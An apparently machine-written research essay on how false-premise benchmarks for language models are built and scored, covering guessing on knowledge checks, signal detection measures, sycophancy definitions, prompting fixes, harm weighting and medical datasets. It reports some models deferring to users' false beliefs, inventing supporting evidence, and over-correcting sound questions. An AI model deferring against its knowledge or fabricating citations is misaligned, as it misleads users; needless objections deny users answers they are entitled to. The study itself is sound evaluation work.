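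Blocking heads adds no facts, so the model must already have had the knowledge. However, this doesn't show that the model became better at detecting errors, because the intervention reduces the false year's influence on the reply and the grader accepts any reply containing the true year. A model could ignore the false year, mention the true one in passing, and be marked correct without telling the user about the mistake.

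The researchers also found that Llama-2-13B was less certain when it gave wrong answers. Their best measure of uncertainty predicted those answers with an AUROC above 0.9, which might suggest that the model partly detected the problem. But to calculate this measure, a program first has to sort the model's sampled answers into correct and incorrect ones, so the measure already contains some of the information it is supposed to predict.

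### How a knowledge check can mislead

A model can pass a yes/no check by guessing. Suppose that it knows a share *k* of the facts and answers "yes" to a share *g* of the others. The share it passes is

*k* + (1 − *k*)*g*.

Suppose a model knows half the facts and guesses correctly on half of the rest. It passes 75% of the knowledge checks, and a third of the facts it passes are ones it doesn't know. Suppose also that it accepts 20% of false premises when it knows the fact and 80% when it doesn't. Among the facts it passed, the acceptance rate will be (2/3 × 20%) + (1/3 × 80%) = 40%. A researcher who trusted the check would conclude that the model accepts 40% of the premises it knows to be false, twice the true figure.

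This kind of guessing complicates a finding by Zhu and colleagues, who expected models to resist false premises best in the subjects they knew best. The averages didn't show this:

| Subject | True facts confirmed (yes/no) | False statements rejected (yes/no) | Open false-premise questions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.8% | 77.6% | 58.6% |
| Art | 61.4% | 79.9% | 51.3% |
| Places | 58.6% | 87.3% | 63.0% |

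The models confirmed the most facts about people but were worst at rejecting false statements about them, and the reverse was true for places. Zhu and colleagues conclude that knowledge and resistance to false premises are not positively correlated.

Three subjects are too few to establish that. The models also saw false versions only of facts they had already confirmed, so the second and third columns should mostly exclude failures caused by missing knowledge. A tendency to say "yes" raises the values in the first column and lowers those in the second, which could produce the pattern on yes/no questions even if knowledge did help.

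The scores of individual models fit this last explanation. On art, models that confirmed more true facts tended to reject fewer false statements (the correlation across the ten models is about −0.72). The correlation is close to zero without the two Baichuan2 models, which usually answered "yes", and Llama-2-13B, which usually answered "no".

An open question is harder to answer correctly by guessing, but scores may still be hard to compare across models. When each model is tested only on the facts it passes the check on, a more knowledgeable model faces false premises about more obscure facts, and its score could fall for that reason alone. Researchers could also report results on the facts that all the models know, although these will mostly be famous ones.

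Another difficulty is that a model may recall a fact when asked one way but not another. It may answer "New York City" when asked where Lennon died, but fail to recall this when the question mentions "Liverpool". The attention-head experiment suggests that this happens. Chen and colleagues' drug-name study has a similar limitation because it relied on earlier recall tests.

One alternative is to drop the selection and ask about the same claim in several ways. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, GPT-OSS 20B rejected false claims 49 percentage points less often when the user demanded an article supporting them than when the question was neutral. So for at least 49% of the claims, the model rejected the neutral version but not the demanding one. Some of the correct rejections of neutral questions may have been lucky, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

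*Pushback in a Haystack* makes a similar comparison with false statements from a multiple-choice exam. In one version, the user asks whether the statement is true. In another, the user is a student revising for an exam who wants search terms or resources related to it. Models generally pushed back less in the second case, though the gap was small for two Qwen 3.5 models. Every model was given the same statements, so the differences between models don't come from different test items.

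### A warning signal that doesn't reach the answer

A model's internal activity may indicate that a question is faulty even when the model answers it normally. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, a study from August 2026, looked for this in impossible maths and code problems. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but a model may answer 0.

The researchers recorded each model's activations as it read possible and impossible problems, before it wrote anything. They found a direction in these activations that separated the two kinds of problem, with an average AUROC of 0.939 across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

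They then compared this direction with the one associated with refusing harmful requests. The cosine between the two averaged 0.087, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles, so the signals for "impossible" and "refuse" were almost unrelated. The researchers argue that models represent the impossibility but that this information doesn't reach the mechanism that would make them decline.

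To test whether the signal affects behaviour, the researchers added it while models were writing. At the highest strength, Mistral-7B treated as invalid 35.4% of the valid code problems it had previously answered normally. Adding a random direction had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the signal affects Mistral-7B's behaviour, but the other three models tested did not show strong effects in both directions and in both maths and code.

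The evidence is much weaker for false premises. Without further training, the method separated FalseQA's false-premise questions from its sound ones with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.90, depending on the model. The researchers didn't test whether changing the signal made models correct those premises. FalseQA's errors are also unusually obvious, and Wagner's classifiers did only moderately well on the subtler questions in CREPE. A model might well have a usable signal for an obvious error, such as the sun having eyes, but not for a subtler one, such as Lennon dying in Liverpool.

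If a signal is present but doesn't affect the answer, the model isn't necessarily deferring to the user. In the formula above, *c* would include these cases as well as true deference. The two may need different fixes, since a model that doesn't connect the signal to its answer needs training to act on it, whatever the user's attitude.

### Doubts in the reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers can check these steps for signs of why a model failed. For *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, researchers read 240 cases in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the reasoning expressed uncertainty. In 43%, the model selected favourable evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. In about 12%, it made up evidence, almost always when the user had requested an article.

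The researchers describe some of this behavior as deceptive. The cases with selective evidence are the best candidates for deference. The model expressed uncertainty in 57% of the failures, but that doesn't mean it had detected the error. In 82% of those uncertain cases, or about 47% of all failures, it went on to make small factual mistakes that led it to the wrong conclusion. Many of these look more like poor recall than a decision to please the user.

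A user who wants an article supporting a claim has asked for one-sided writing. A model that leaves out contrary evidence may therefore partly be following instructions, but that is a weaker excuse for inventing a citation.

Another approach is to change the start of the reply. *Pushback in a Haystack* made models begin with "Wait a minute" on 500 requests per model and language. In English, this made some models push back as often as they did when the user directly asked whether the statement was true. The phrase contains no facts about the subject, so these models must have had enough knowledge to object more often than they did without it.

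But the result doesn't show whether the model had missed the false premises or deferred to the user. People often say "wait a minute" just before they object, so the phrase could prompt the model to check the statement, or just make it disagree without checking. Some of the extra objections were to true statements, which fits the second explanation.

### Accommodation

A model might also fail to check a premise because of accommodation, the habit of adjusting to what a speaker presupposes. On the standard philosophical account, developed by David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, accommodation isn't automatic. Listeners do it to keep the conversation going, and sometimes they shouldn't, for example when they know the presupposition is false.

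Models learn from a lot of text in which people accommodate one another, so they may learn to accept presuppositions and focus on what the speaker wants to know. This could partly explain why Llama-2-13B did much worse when Yuan and colleagues asked about a film's characters than when they asked why it came out in the false year.

Missed detection explains this difference more easily than deference does, because the user appears to hold the same false belief about the date in both questions. Accommodation may be one reason why detection fails. If so, telling a model to check the details that a question mentions in passing would help more than telling it to disagree more readily.

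### When is it sycophancy?

Researchers often call acceptance of false premises "sycophancy". *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) cites a popular definition of sycophancy as giving answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. This seems to imply that the model could have answered truthfully, so the definition wouldn't cover a model that accepts a false claim about where Lennon died because it lacks the correct information.

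Other definitions are looser. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) uses a typology that defines "informational sycophancy" as alignment with demonstrably false claims. Taken literally, this would include every case in a Wikidata test where a model accepts a false premise, whatever the cause. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, argue that the word covers several behaviours, so results are hard to compare and a fix for one behaviour may not work for another.

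A failure can be labeled deference when a model demonstrably has the right answer and abandons it because of what the user believes or wants. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) gives a clear case. A model at first corrects the belief that swimming right after a meal causes dangerous stomach cramps. It holds its position through three rounds of pushback, then endorses the belief on the fifth turn. Neither missing knowledge nor missed detection can explain this reversal, because the model had already corrected the belief.

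A single generated question gives much less to go on. Someone who asks "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?" shows no particular attachment to Liverpool. To test for deference, a designer could compare two versions:

- "I've always been sure that John Lennon died in Liverpool. Where in the city was it?"
- "A quiz asks where in Liverpool John Lennon died. What should I write?"

Both versions contain the same false premise, but only the first user expresses a belief in it. If a model accepts the premise much more often in the first version, the user's stated belief is probably affecting the answer.

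Yielding to a user isn't always wrong. *SWAY* (2026), which measures how presuppositions in a prompt shift models' answers, notes that a model should change its answer when it gets new evidence. This makes it less clear how to interpret a result from *Pushback in a Haystack*, in which models challenged false statements less when the user attributed them to a textbook than to a friend. Giving the textbook more weight is reasonable if the model is unsure of the fact, since textbooks are usually more reliable than friends. It is harder to defend if the model would confidently reject the same statement on its own.

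A wrong diagnosis can also make things worse. When *SWAY* explicitly told models not to be sycophantic, Llama agreed with users even more, while Claude Haiku and Claude Opus disagreed with users more than they had without the instruction.

### What a test maker should report

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Although 78.2% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, only 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured it, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These figures are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that were reviewed twice.

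Their advice applies directly to false-premise tests. If a test requires knowledge of the world but isn't meant to measure it, they recommend testing that knowledge first and adjusting the scores. They also recommend measuring the parts of a complex ability separately and checking whether failures come from the ability being tested or from something else.

A generator can do much of this cheaply, because it can make several items from one fact:

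| Item | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Where did John Lennon die? | Missing knowledge |
| Direct check | Did John Lennon die in Liverpool? | Missing knowledge, or knowledge that the model can't use against this error |
| False-premise question | Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die? | If the model passes the first two, missed detection, accommodation or deference |
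| Stated belief | I'm sure John Lennon died in Liverpool. Where in the city was it? | If the model passes the first three, deference |

Publishing the results for every fact, including those the model doesn't know, would let readers calculate both terms of the acceptance formula. Each test question also needs a version with a true premise as a control.

Test makers should also compare their scores with those from other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two standard requirements from psychology. Scores on tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). Two false-premise tests built by different methods should therefore rank models similarly, and their rankings should differ somewhat from the ranking on plain trivia.

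The second requirement is hard to meet because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. Kearns cites an analysis of 591 models in which pairs of ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.73, so a correlation of 0.7 between two false-premise tests would be weak evidence that they measure anything specific to false premises.

With scores from enough models, researchers could try to estimate the underlying abilities. The simplest model of this kind is

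*x* = *Lf* + *e*,

where *x* is a model's list of test scores, *f* its unobserved abilities, *L* a table of how much each test depends on each ability, and *e* the error. The direct question should depend almost entirely on recall. The false-premise question should depend on recall, detection and willingness to disagree.

In practice, one factor often dominates and mostly reflects model size. To correct for this, Kearns treats size as an influence on abilities, and finds that the resulting estimates predict scores on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws. An analysis of false-premise tests would need a similar correction, because otherwise an apparent ability to detect false premises could reflect little more than model size.

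## How should a test count sound questions that a model wrongly corrects?

A model that objected to every question would get full marks on a test made only of false-premise questions. MultiHoax is such a test, and so was the first version of *Cancer-Myth*. For that version, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models write patients' questions around 994 common myths about cancer. They kept questions that a model answered without correcting the myth, and cancer doctors narrowed these down to 585. A later version adds questions with true premises.

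Adding sound items exposes such a model, but the designer must then decide how to combine the results on the two kinds of item. Overall accuracy depends on the mix of items, which the designer chooses. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models confirm false claims about locations, rejects raw accuracy for this reason.

### Ability and readiness to object

Signal detection theory gives separate measures of how well a model tells false premises from true ones and how readily it objects. Both are calculated from the hit rate *H*, which is the share of false-premise items that the model objects to, and the false-alarm rate *F*, which is the share of sound items that it objects to.

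The theory assumes that each question gives the model some amount of evidence that a premise is false, and that the model objects when the evidence passes a threshold. False premises produce more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to when language models should act, gives the standard formulas:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

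*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. *d*′ is the distance between the two groups, and it is 0 when the model can't distinguish them. *c* is the position of the threshold, which is negative if the model objects readily and positive if it rarely objects.

When Wang and colleagues had models check Syn-(QA)² premises without reference material, Llama 3 8B rejected 96.0% of the false premises but accepted only 22.7% of the true ones. Its *H* is therefore 0.960 and its *F* is 0.773, so *d*′ = 1.75 − 0.75 = 1.00. In the same test, Gemini 3 Flash had an *H* of 0.923 and an *F* of 0.260, so *d*′ = 1.43 + 0.64 = 2.07.

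| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 77.3% | 1.00 | −1.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.3% | 26.0% | 2.07 | −0.39 |
| On-device model | 30.9% | 0.7% | 1.96 | 1.48 |

The last row uses figures from *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*. The model in that row caught less than a third of the false premises, yet by this measure it distinguished them from sound questions about as well as Gemini did, and much better than Llama. The comparison is loose because the questions were different and the false-alarm rate comes from a single refusal in 150, but it shows how misleading a hit rate alone can be.

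The simple average of the two accuracies, used earlier, depends on the model's threshold as well as its ability. Llama averaged 59%, but with the same *d*′ and a neutral threshold, it would have averaged 69%.

The formulas don't work for a model that objects to everything, because *z*(1) is infinite. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how models judge whether a text is AI-written, applies a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of objections and 1 to the number of items before calculating each rate. With 300 items of each kind, both rates become 300.5/301 and *d*′ is 0, which is correct because the model doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

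The same paper tests whether the theory fits language models by telling them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts are AI-written, which should move the threshold without changing *d*′. The designer of a false-premise test could likewise tell the model how many of the questions contain errors.

### Telling a model to look for errors

Wagner tried to get more corrections by asking for them, using 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B never explicitly challenged a false premise. When the prompt told it to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound questions. For example, it wrongly said that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen 2.5 7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart.

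Wagner concludes that the instruction moves the model's threshold but adds no knowledge. As a remedy, he tested a classifier, trained on the model's internal activity, that decides which questions get the warning. With the classifier, Llama challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. That raises *d*′ from about 0.5 to 0.9, though the model now misses more than half of the false premises.

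Zhu, Chen and colleagues found much the same in medicine when they tuned a prompt with GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that work best. The tuned prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on false-premise questions from 41% to 88%, but lowered its accuracy on sound ones from 96% to 68%. The model's *d*′ hardly changed (1.5 before and 1.6 after), while *c* went from 0.99 to −0.35. Its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, also fell by seven points.

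GPT-4o became somewhat better at telling false premises from sound questions. Its *d*′ rose from 0 to 0.7, as its accuracy rose from 12% to 68% on false premises and fell from 88% to 59% on sound questions. But its *d*′ started at 0 partly because about half of the candidate questions were ones GPT-4o had already failed, which lowered its initial accuracy on false premises.

*FPCO-Dialog* (2026), which tests models on conversations about images, reports that the models wrongly corrected only about 1% of statements with true premises. But the true-premise statements all came before the first false one, so the figure doesn't show whether models become suspicious once a user has made a mistake.

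### Ten methods on four question sets

The broadest evidence comes from an August 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues. They tested Gemini 3 Flash and four small models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on the natural questions in (QA)² and CREPE, the single-fact questions in Syn-(QA)², and Cancer-Myth. They varied the amount of reference material.

They compared plain answering with nine methods meant to catch false premises, though they didn't run every method on every model. The table shows Gemini's average scores out of 5 on Cancer-Myth, without reference material, for eight of these ten approaches.

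| Method | What the model has to do | False-premise questions | Sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answering | Answer the question | 2.19 | 5.00 |
| GEPA, tuned on both kinds | Follow a tuned prompt | 3.01 | 4.89 |
| Self-Dual-Critique | Look for errors, then answer | 3.16 | 3.90 |
| Extract and check | List the premises, check each, then answer | 3.30 | 3.87 |
| Question to Statement | Turn the question into a statement first, then extract and check | 4.37 | 3.47 |
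| PreWoMe | List the premises, write feedback on them, then answer | 4.52 | 3.64 |
| FP Identification | Decide whether the question has a false premise, then answer or object | 4.70 | 1.21 |
| GEPA, tuned on false premises only | Follow a tuned prompt | 4.90 | 2.56 |

Wang and colleagues found that methods that did better on false premises generally did worse on sound questions, across almost all their models and question sets. The size of the loss varied. On (QA)², with all the reference passages supplied, PreWoMe raised Gemini's share of top marks on false premises from 85% to 92% and lowered it on sound questions only from 99% to 96%.

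An exception was Syn-(QA)² without passages, where PreWoMe gave the small Gemma model better scores than plain answering on both kinds of question. Plain answering did badly there because the facts are obscure and Gemma often replied to sound questions with doubts.

The two remaining methods change the model itself. Blocking the attention heads that Yuan and colleagues had found using film questions made little difference in almost every case. After training on false-premise questions, Qwen 2.5 7B got the lowest possible score on every sound question in Cancer-Myth. Its false-premise training questions were all about cancer, while the sound ones came from a general science set, so it had probably learned to object to any question about cancer. When both kinds came from CREPE, the training changed little.

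Wang and colleagues compared the judge model's grades with those of three graduate students on the other three sets, but not on Cancer-Myth, because that would have required medical expertise.

### Why the checks reject true premises

In the fact-checking test, Wang and colleagues supplied the premises, but the small models still rejected most of the true ones, so finding the premises wasn't the models' main problem.

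This happens partly because the prompt requires a one-word answer, "true" or "false", with no option for "I don't know", so a model tends to answer "false" when it can't confirm a premise. The next prompt then states that the question contains a false premise and instructs the answering model to correct it. As a result, the user is told that the premise is false when the model only lacked the knowledge to confirm it.

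Long questions make matters worse, because the extract-and-check method objects if any premise fails. If a checker wrongly rejects each true premise with probability *r*, and the errors are independent, a sound question with *m* premises gets a needless correction with probability

1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*.

With Gemini's error rate of 26%, that would be 26% for one premise and 59% for three.

On Cancer-Myth, Gemini rejected 67% of the true premises, so by the formula it should have challenged at least 67% of the sound questions. With extract and check, it challenged only 32%. Gemini may have extracted premises that were easier to confirm, but the supplied list also seems faulty. In one question, a pregnant woman's oncologist has recommended ending the pregnancy so that she can be treated for breast cancer. The annotator recorded the premise that ending a pregnancy is recommended for breast cancer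 treatment. That is doubtful at best as a general statement, so a model that rejects it has not necessarily made a mistake.

More evidence helped the small models up to a point. With the four most relevant passages, Llama 3 8B accepted 44.3% of the true premises in Syn-(QA)², up from 22.7%, and its *d*′ rose from 1.0 to 1.5. With all the passages, it accepted only 12.7%. Gemini's reasoning mode lowered accuracy on true premises in all eight comparisons, in one case from 67.7% to 53.0%.

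Only Gemini could search the web. Compared with no evidence, web search raised its accuracy on true premises from 74.0% to 76.3% on Syn-(QA)² and lowered it from 32.8% to 31.0% on Cancer-Myth. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues call the improvement on true premises substantial, but that is true only in comparison with the passages they had collected.

Web search made a much bigger difference to some of the full answers. With the GEPA prompt tuned only on false premises, Gemini challenged 75% of the sound cancer questions without web search and 33% with it, and still got top marks on 91% of the false-premise ones. With FP Identification, web search cut the share of sound questions challenged from 95% to 1%, but it also cut top marks on false-premise questions from 92% to 28%. Plain answering gets about 28% too, so search had mostly stopped the model from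 objecting.

### How often do real questions have false premises?

Half of the questions in Syn-(QA)² have false premises. If real questions rarely have them, a method that catches more false premises may still make a chatbot worse overall if it also wrongly corrects more sound questions.

Wang and colleagues estimated the real share from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They labelled 100 questions and found false premises in about 13%. With so few questions, the true share could be from about 8% to 21%. The labels are also uncertain, because second annotators disagreed with 15 of the 100 labels, more than the number of false premises found. The first annotator also skipped questions that required expertise, where false premises may be more common and harder to spot.

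Wang and colleagues contrast their 13% with 21% and 25% from earlier collections, but the three figures measure different things.

The 21% comes from *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021), which studied Natural Questions, a set of Google searches paired with Wikipedia pages. It is the estimated share of *unanswerable* questions with a premise that the page doesn't support. About half of the set is unanswerable, so the share of all questions would be about 11%. That probably overstates the share with false premises, since a premise can be true without appearing on a particular page. Yu and colleagues put the share with false premises at under 5%.

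The 25% is Yu and colleagues' figure for the Reddit questions in CREPE. Another study of the same forum found 10%, because it didn't count premises that commenters only partly rejected.

The share of questions with false assumptions also depends on the subject. For *What Patients Really Ask*, Xiong, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected questions that Google suggests about the 200 most prescribed drugs in the United States, and found incorrect assumptions in a "considerable portion" of them. Such assumptions were more likely to appear after questions that contained errors. A person who starts with one false belief may therefore ask several flawed questions in a row, and an average over all users would hide this.

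### Weighting by frequency

Let *P*_F be the share of real questions with a false premise, *V*_F a method's average score on such questions, and *V*_T its average score on sound ones. A randomly chosen question has a false premise with probability *P*_F and is sound with probability 1 − *P*_F, so the expected score is

*P*_F·*V*_F + (1 − *P*_F)·*V*_T.

Suppose method A scores 2 on false-premise questions and 5 on sound ones, while method B scores 5 and 4. On a test with equal numbers of each, B wins by 4.5 to 3.5. If 13% of questions have false premises, A wins by 4.61 to 4.13. They tie at 25%, so with these scores the choice depends on whether users are more like those in WildChat or those in CREPE.

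Using 13%, Wang and colleagues conclude that plain answering is the best method and FP Identification the worst. For Gemini on Cancer-Myth, FP Identification scores only 1.66. Plain answering doesn't always lead, though, because its 4.63 there effectively ties with the 4.65 of the GEPA prompt tuned on both kinds of question. Averaged over the four amounts of reference material, plain answering and that GEPA prompt both score 4.65.

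### Weighting by harm

The weighted score treats a point lost on a false premise as no worse than a point lost on a sound question, which is hard to defend in medicine. One question in Cancer-Myth comes from someone whose 70-year-old mother has advanced lymphoma. Companions have told her that no treatment will be done, and the family wants to know what to expect. A model could answer by describing palliative care, but advanced lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable. Zhu, Chen and colleagues point out that such an answer could lead a patient to delay or give up effective treatment. A needless correction would more often waste some of the user's time and annoy them.

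To include harm, let each point lost on a false-premise question count *w* times as much as one lost on a sound question. Dividing by the total weight keeps the result on the same scale:

(*wP*_F·*V*_F + (1 − *P*_F)·*V*_T) / (*wP*_F + 1 − *P*_F).

The table applies this to four of Gemini's methods on Cancer-Myth, with *P*_F still at 13%.

| Method | *w* = 1 | *w* = 3 | *w* = 10 | *w* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
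| Plain answering | 4.63 | 4.13 | 3.32 | 2.70 |
| GEPA, both kinds | 4.65 | 4.31 | 3.76 | 3.35 |
| PreWoMe | 3.75 | 3.91 | 4.17 | 4.36 |
| GEPA, false premises only | 2.86 | 3.28 | 3.96 | 4.47 |

Plain answering scores below some of the other methods as soon as accepted falsehoods count for noticeably more than needless corrections. Once *w* passes about 6, it scores below even the method that challenges premises most often. If 30% of cancer patients' questions had false premises, that threshold would be about 2.

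Missing the lymphoma error is very likely at least six times as bad as questioning a true premise, so Wang and colleagues' ranking shouldn't guide the design of a medical chatbot. The ranking is more persuasive for general use, where most false premises are about things like the year a film came out.

Needless corrections can also do harm. A model that wrongly disputes an oncologist's advice could lead a patient to refuse treatment, and people who keep getting baseless corrections may learn to ignore valid ones. The right *w* therefore depends on the question, and a single value for a whole test is a rough average.

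The same reasoning gives a rule for when to object. Let *p* be the probability that a premise is false, and suppose that accepting a false premise is *k* times as bad as correcting a true one. Accepting has an expected cost of *pk* and objecting has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so the model should object when

*p* > 1/(1 + *k*).

If accepting a false premise and objecting to a sound one are equally bad, the model should object only when the premise is more likely false than true. If accepting a false premise is nine times as bad, the model should object once the chance that the premise is false exceeds 10%. A good medical chatbot would therefore have a higher false-alarm rate than a good trivia chatbot with the same *d*′. Test makers can't know every use in advance, but if they publish the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, a hospital and a quiz app developer can each apply their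 own weights.

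## Do generated questions predict how models handle flawed requests from real users?

We don't yet know whether generated questions predict how models handle flawed requests from real users, because no published study seems to have correlated scores on generated and natural false premises across a large group of models. The available evidence suggests that a model's score on generated questions is a poor estimate of how often it would fail real users. The evidence is mixed on whether generated questions rank models correctly, and somewhat more encouraging on whether they reveal the side effects of a fix.

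### Flawed requests that nobody designed

Most generated false-premise questions are short, and a single wrong name makes the premise false. Questions from real users can look very different. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer people's medical questions. In one example, which the researchers made up to resemble real posts, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe. The toe is red, she thinks there is a splinter in it, and she asks how best to remove it.

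Everything she reports may be true, but she wrongly assumes she can safely treat the toe at home. A foot infection can quickly become serious in someone with diabetes, and the physicians on the team thought she should go to an emergency department. No triple in Wikidata contradicts her question, and replacing one name wouldn't fix it.

Clinicians often handle such posts by answering a different question from the one the patient asked, which the researchers call redirection. The researchers used redirection to find flawed questions automatically. For each of 33,090 posts, GPT-5 summarized the patient's question in one sentence, then summarized the question the clinician had in effect answered. If the two differed substantially, the model listed the misconceptions the clinician had corrected. Further filtering left 1,103 posts, about 3% of the total.

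A physician checked 300 of the flagged posts and rejected only seven. The same check on 60 unflagged posts found one redirection that the program had missed. Sambara and colleagues call this a false negative rate of under 2%, but they divided by the number of unflagged posts rather than the number of redirections. There are roughly 32,000 unflagged posts, so if one in 60 is typical, the program missed more than 500 redirections, about a third of the total. One case is too few to estimate this well, but if the missed cases are the subtler ones, the dataset is easier than the forum posts it came from.

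The clinicians redirected patients for several reasons:

- Some patients didn't realize that their symptoms were urgent, or wanted advice on something dangerous, such as an extreme fast.
- Some misread a measurement or assumed a diagnosis. In one example, a person finds a small bump under an arm and asks about the best treatments for lymphoma.
- Some wanted a prediction that nobody could make from the information they gave.

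The lymphoma question fits the definition of a false-premise item quite well. But a request for help with a fast may not assume anything untrue, and a request for an impossible prediction is closer to an unanswerable question. Even a perfect test of false premises would therefore cover only some of the requests a good doctor would redirect.

### Correcting the error and answering anyway

Sambara and colleagues gave 100 of the posts to five models and scored whether each reply corrected at least one false assumption and whether it accommodated the mistake by giving the patient what they had asked for. Physicians wrote a separate condition for each post, such as whether the reply described how to remove a splinter. GPT-5 graded the replies and agreed with physicians on 93% of a sample for each measure. Using Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge made no major difference.

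The last column below is the smallest possible overlap between the two measures. For example, if 88 of 100 replies corrected an assumption and 73 gave the requested help, at least 61 must have done both.

| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Gave the requested help | Did both, at minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88 | 73 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78 | 60 | 38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72 | 80 | 52 |
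| MedGemma 27B | 71 | 74 | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 74 | 24 |

GPT-5's reply about the toe warned the woman not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, then explained how to remove it. Physicians read ten GPT-5 replies that corrected an assumption, and in three the correction took up 5% of the text or less.

A test built from Wikidata can hardly detect when a model corrects a false premise but still gives the harmful answer. Once a model has said that Lennon died in New York City, the question of where in Liverpool he died has no answer. But instructions for removing a splinter exist whether or not this patient should follow them, so a model can correct her and still give her the dangerous advice. The drug-name requests come closer to testing for this failure, because a model can point out that Tylenol is acetaminophen and still write the misleading letter.

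The choice of measure also affects which model looks best. GPT-5 corrected the most errors, but Opus 4.5 was the least likely to give the requested help. With only 100 posts, the 13-point gap between them on the second measure could just barely be due to chance, and GPT-5, MedGemma and Llama are effectively tied.

The researchers then gave the models a list of the false assumptions in each post, but the models still provided the requested help in 33% (Opus 4.5) to 60% (GPT-5) of cases. Because the false assumptions were listed in the prompt, these failures can't be explained by models lacking knowledge or failing to notice the false assumptions. Sambara and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for answering the question as asked.

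The grading standard is strict. A reply counts as accommodation if it describes splinter removal, even if it also sends the woman to an emergency department. Doctors might reasonably disagree about some of these cases. The set also has no sound items. The posts date from 2013 to 2022 and may be in the models' training data. People may also write differently to a forum than to a chatbot. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are 2025 models, so their successors may do better.

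### Cancer-Myth, halfway between

Language models wrote the questions in Cancer-Myth, but the questions include personal details like those in a forum post. In one, a person diagnosed with breast cancer five years ago still has severe knee pain and asks when "this chemotherapy pain" will end. The question is based on the assumption that chemotherapy caused the pain, though after five years it may well have another cause. In another, a family asks whether to prioritize hepatitis B vaccination to help an uncle recover from liver cancer. The vaccine helps prevent liver cancer but doesn't treat it.

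These errors about causes and treatments are much closer to what patients get wrong than a false place of death is, but they are also harder to label. Zhu, Chen and colleagues generated 1,692 questions that fooled a model and, after balancing the categories, sent 888 of them to cancer doctors, who rejected about a third. In some, the intended correction was that surgery isn't the only option, but the patient in the question was already having surgery on a doctor's advice. Others left out information the right answer depended on, such as the patient's age.

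The scores are low by design because the researchers kept only questions that a model had failed. In the first version, Gemini 1.5 Pro fully corrected 27.2% of the false premises and GPT-4o 5.8%. Scores also depended on which model wrote the questions. Gemini's questions were the hardest for every model, while GPT-4o's were much less effective at misleading Gemini.

In the 2026 version of Cancer-Myth, Zhu, Chen and colleagues report that no model, including GPT-5, corrected more than 43% of the questions. GPT-5 corrected at least one false assumption in 88% of the MedRedFlag posts. The figures differ partly because Cancer-Myth selects for difficulty and requires a full correction, while MedRedFlag gives credit for addressing any one of several errors. Neither figure estimates how often GPT-5 corrects patients in general.

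### Three things a test could predict

A generated test could rank models correctly and still mislead in other ways. Suppose three models correct 60%, 70% and 80% of generated false premises, but only 30%, 40% and 50% of real ones. The order is the same, but the test underestimates each model's failure rate on real questions by 30 points. Now suppose a new prompt adds 15 points on the generated questions and nothing on the real ones. The test would still help in choosing a model, but it would be misleading about whether to use the prompt.

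A regulator who wants to know how many users are being misled needs the average failure rate on generated questions to match the rate on real requests. A hospital choosing between chatbots needs only their ranking to be the same, and a developer testing a fix needs to know that it will have a similar effect on real requests.

### Average scores

Syn-(QA)² provides the most direct comparison, testing GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B on both its generated questions and the search queries in (QA)². GPT-4 detected false premises better in the search queries than in the generated questions. Llama-2-70B's results can't be used for this comparison because it called nearly everything false on both sets.

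The only informative result left is GPT-4's, and the obvious explanation for it is that popular search queries are mostly about well-known things, while Syn-(QA)² is designed to cover obscure ones. A generated test like this would exaggerate how often GPT-4 fails people who ask about famous subjects, but it might be about right for people who ask about obscure ones, such as minor Bollywood actors.

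In other tasks, generated questions tend to be easier than human-written ones. For *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, DROP (reasoning about numbers) and CondaQA (negation). GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the original DROP questions and 84.8 on the generated ones, and the other four models' scores also rose by at least 16 points.

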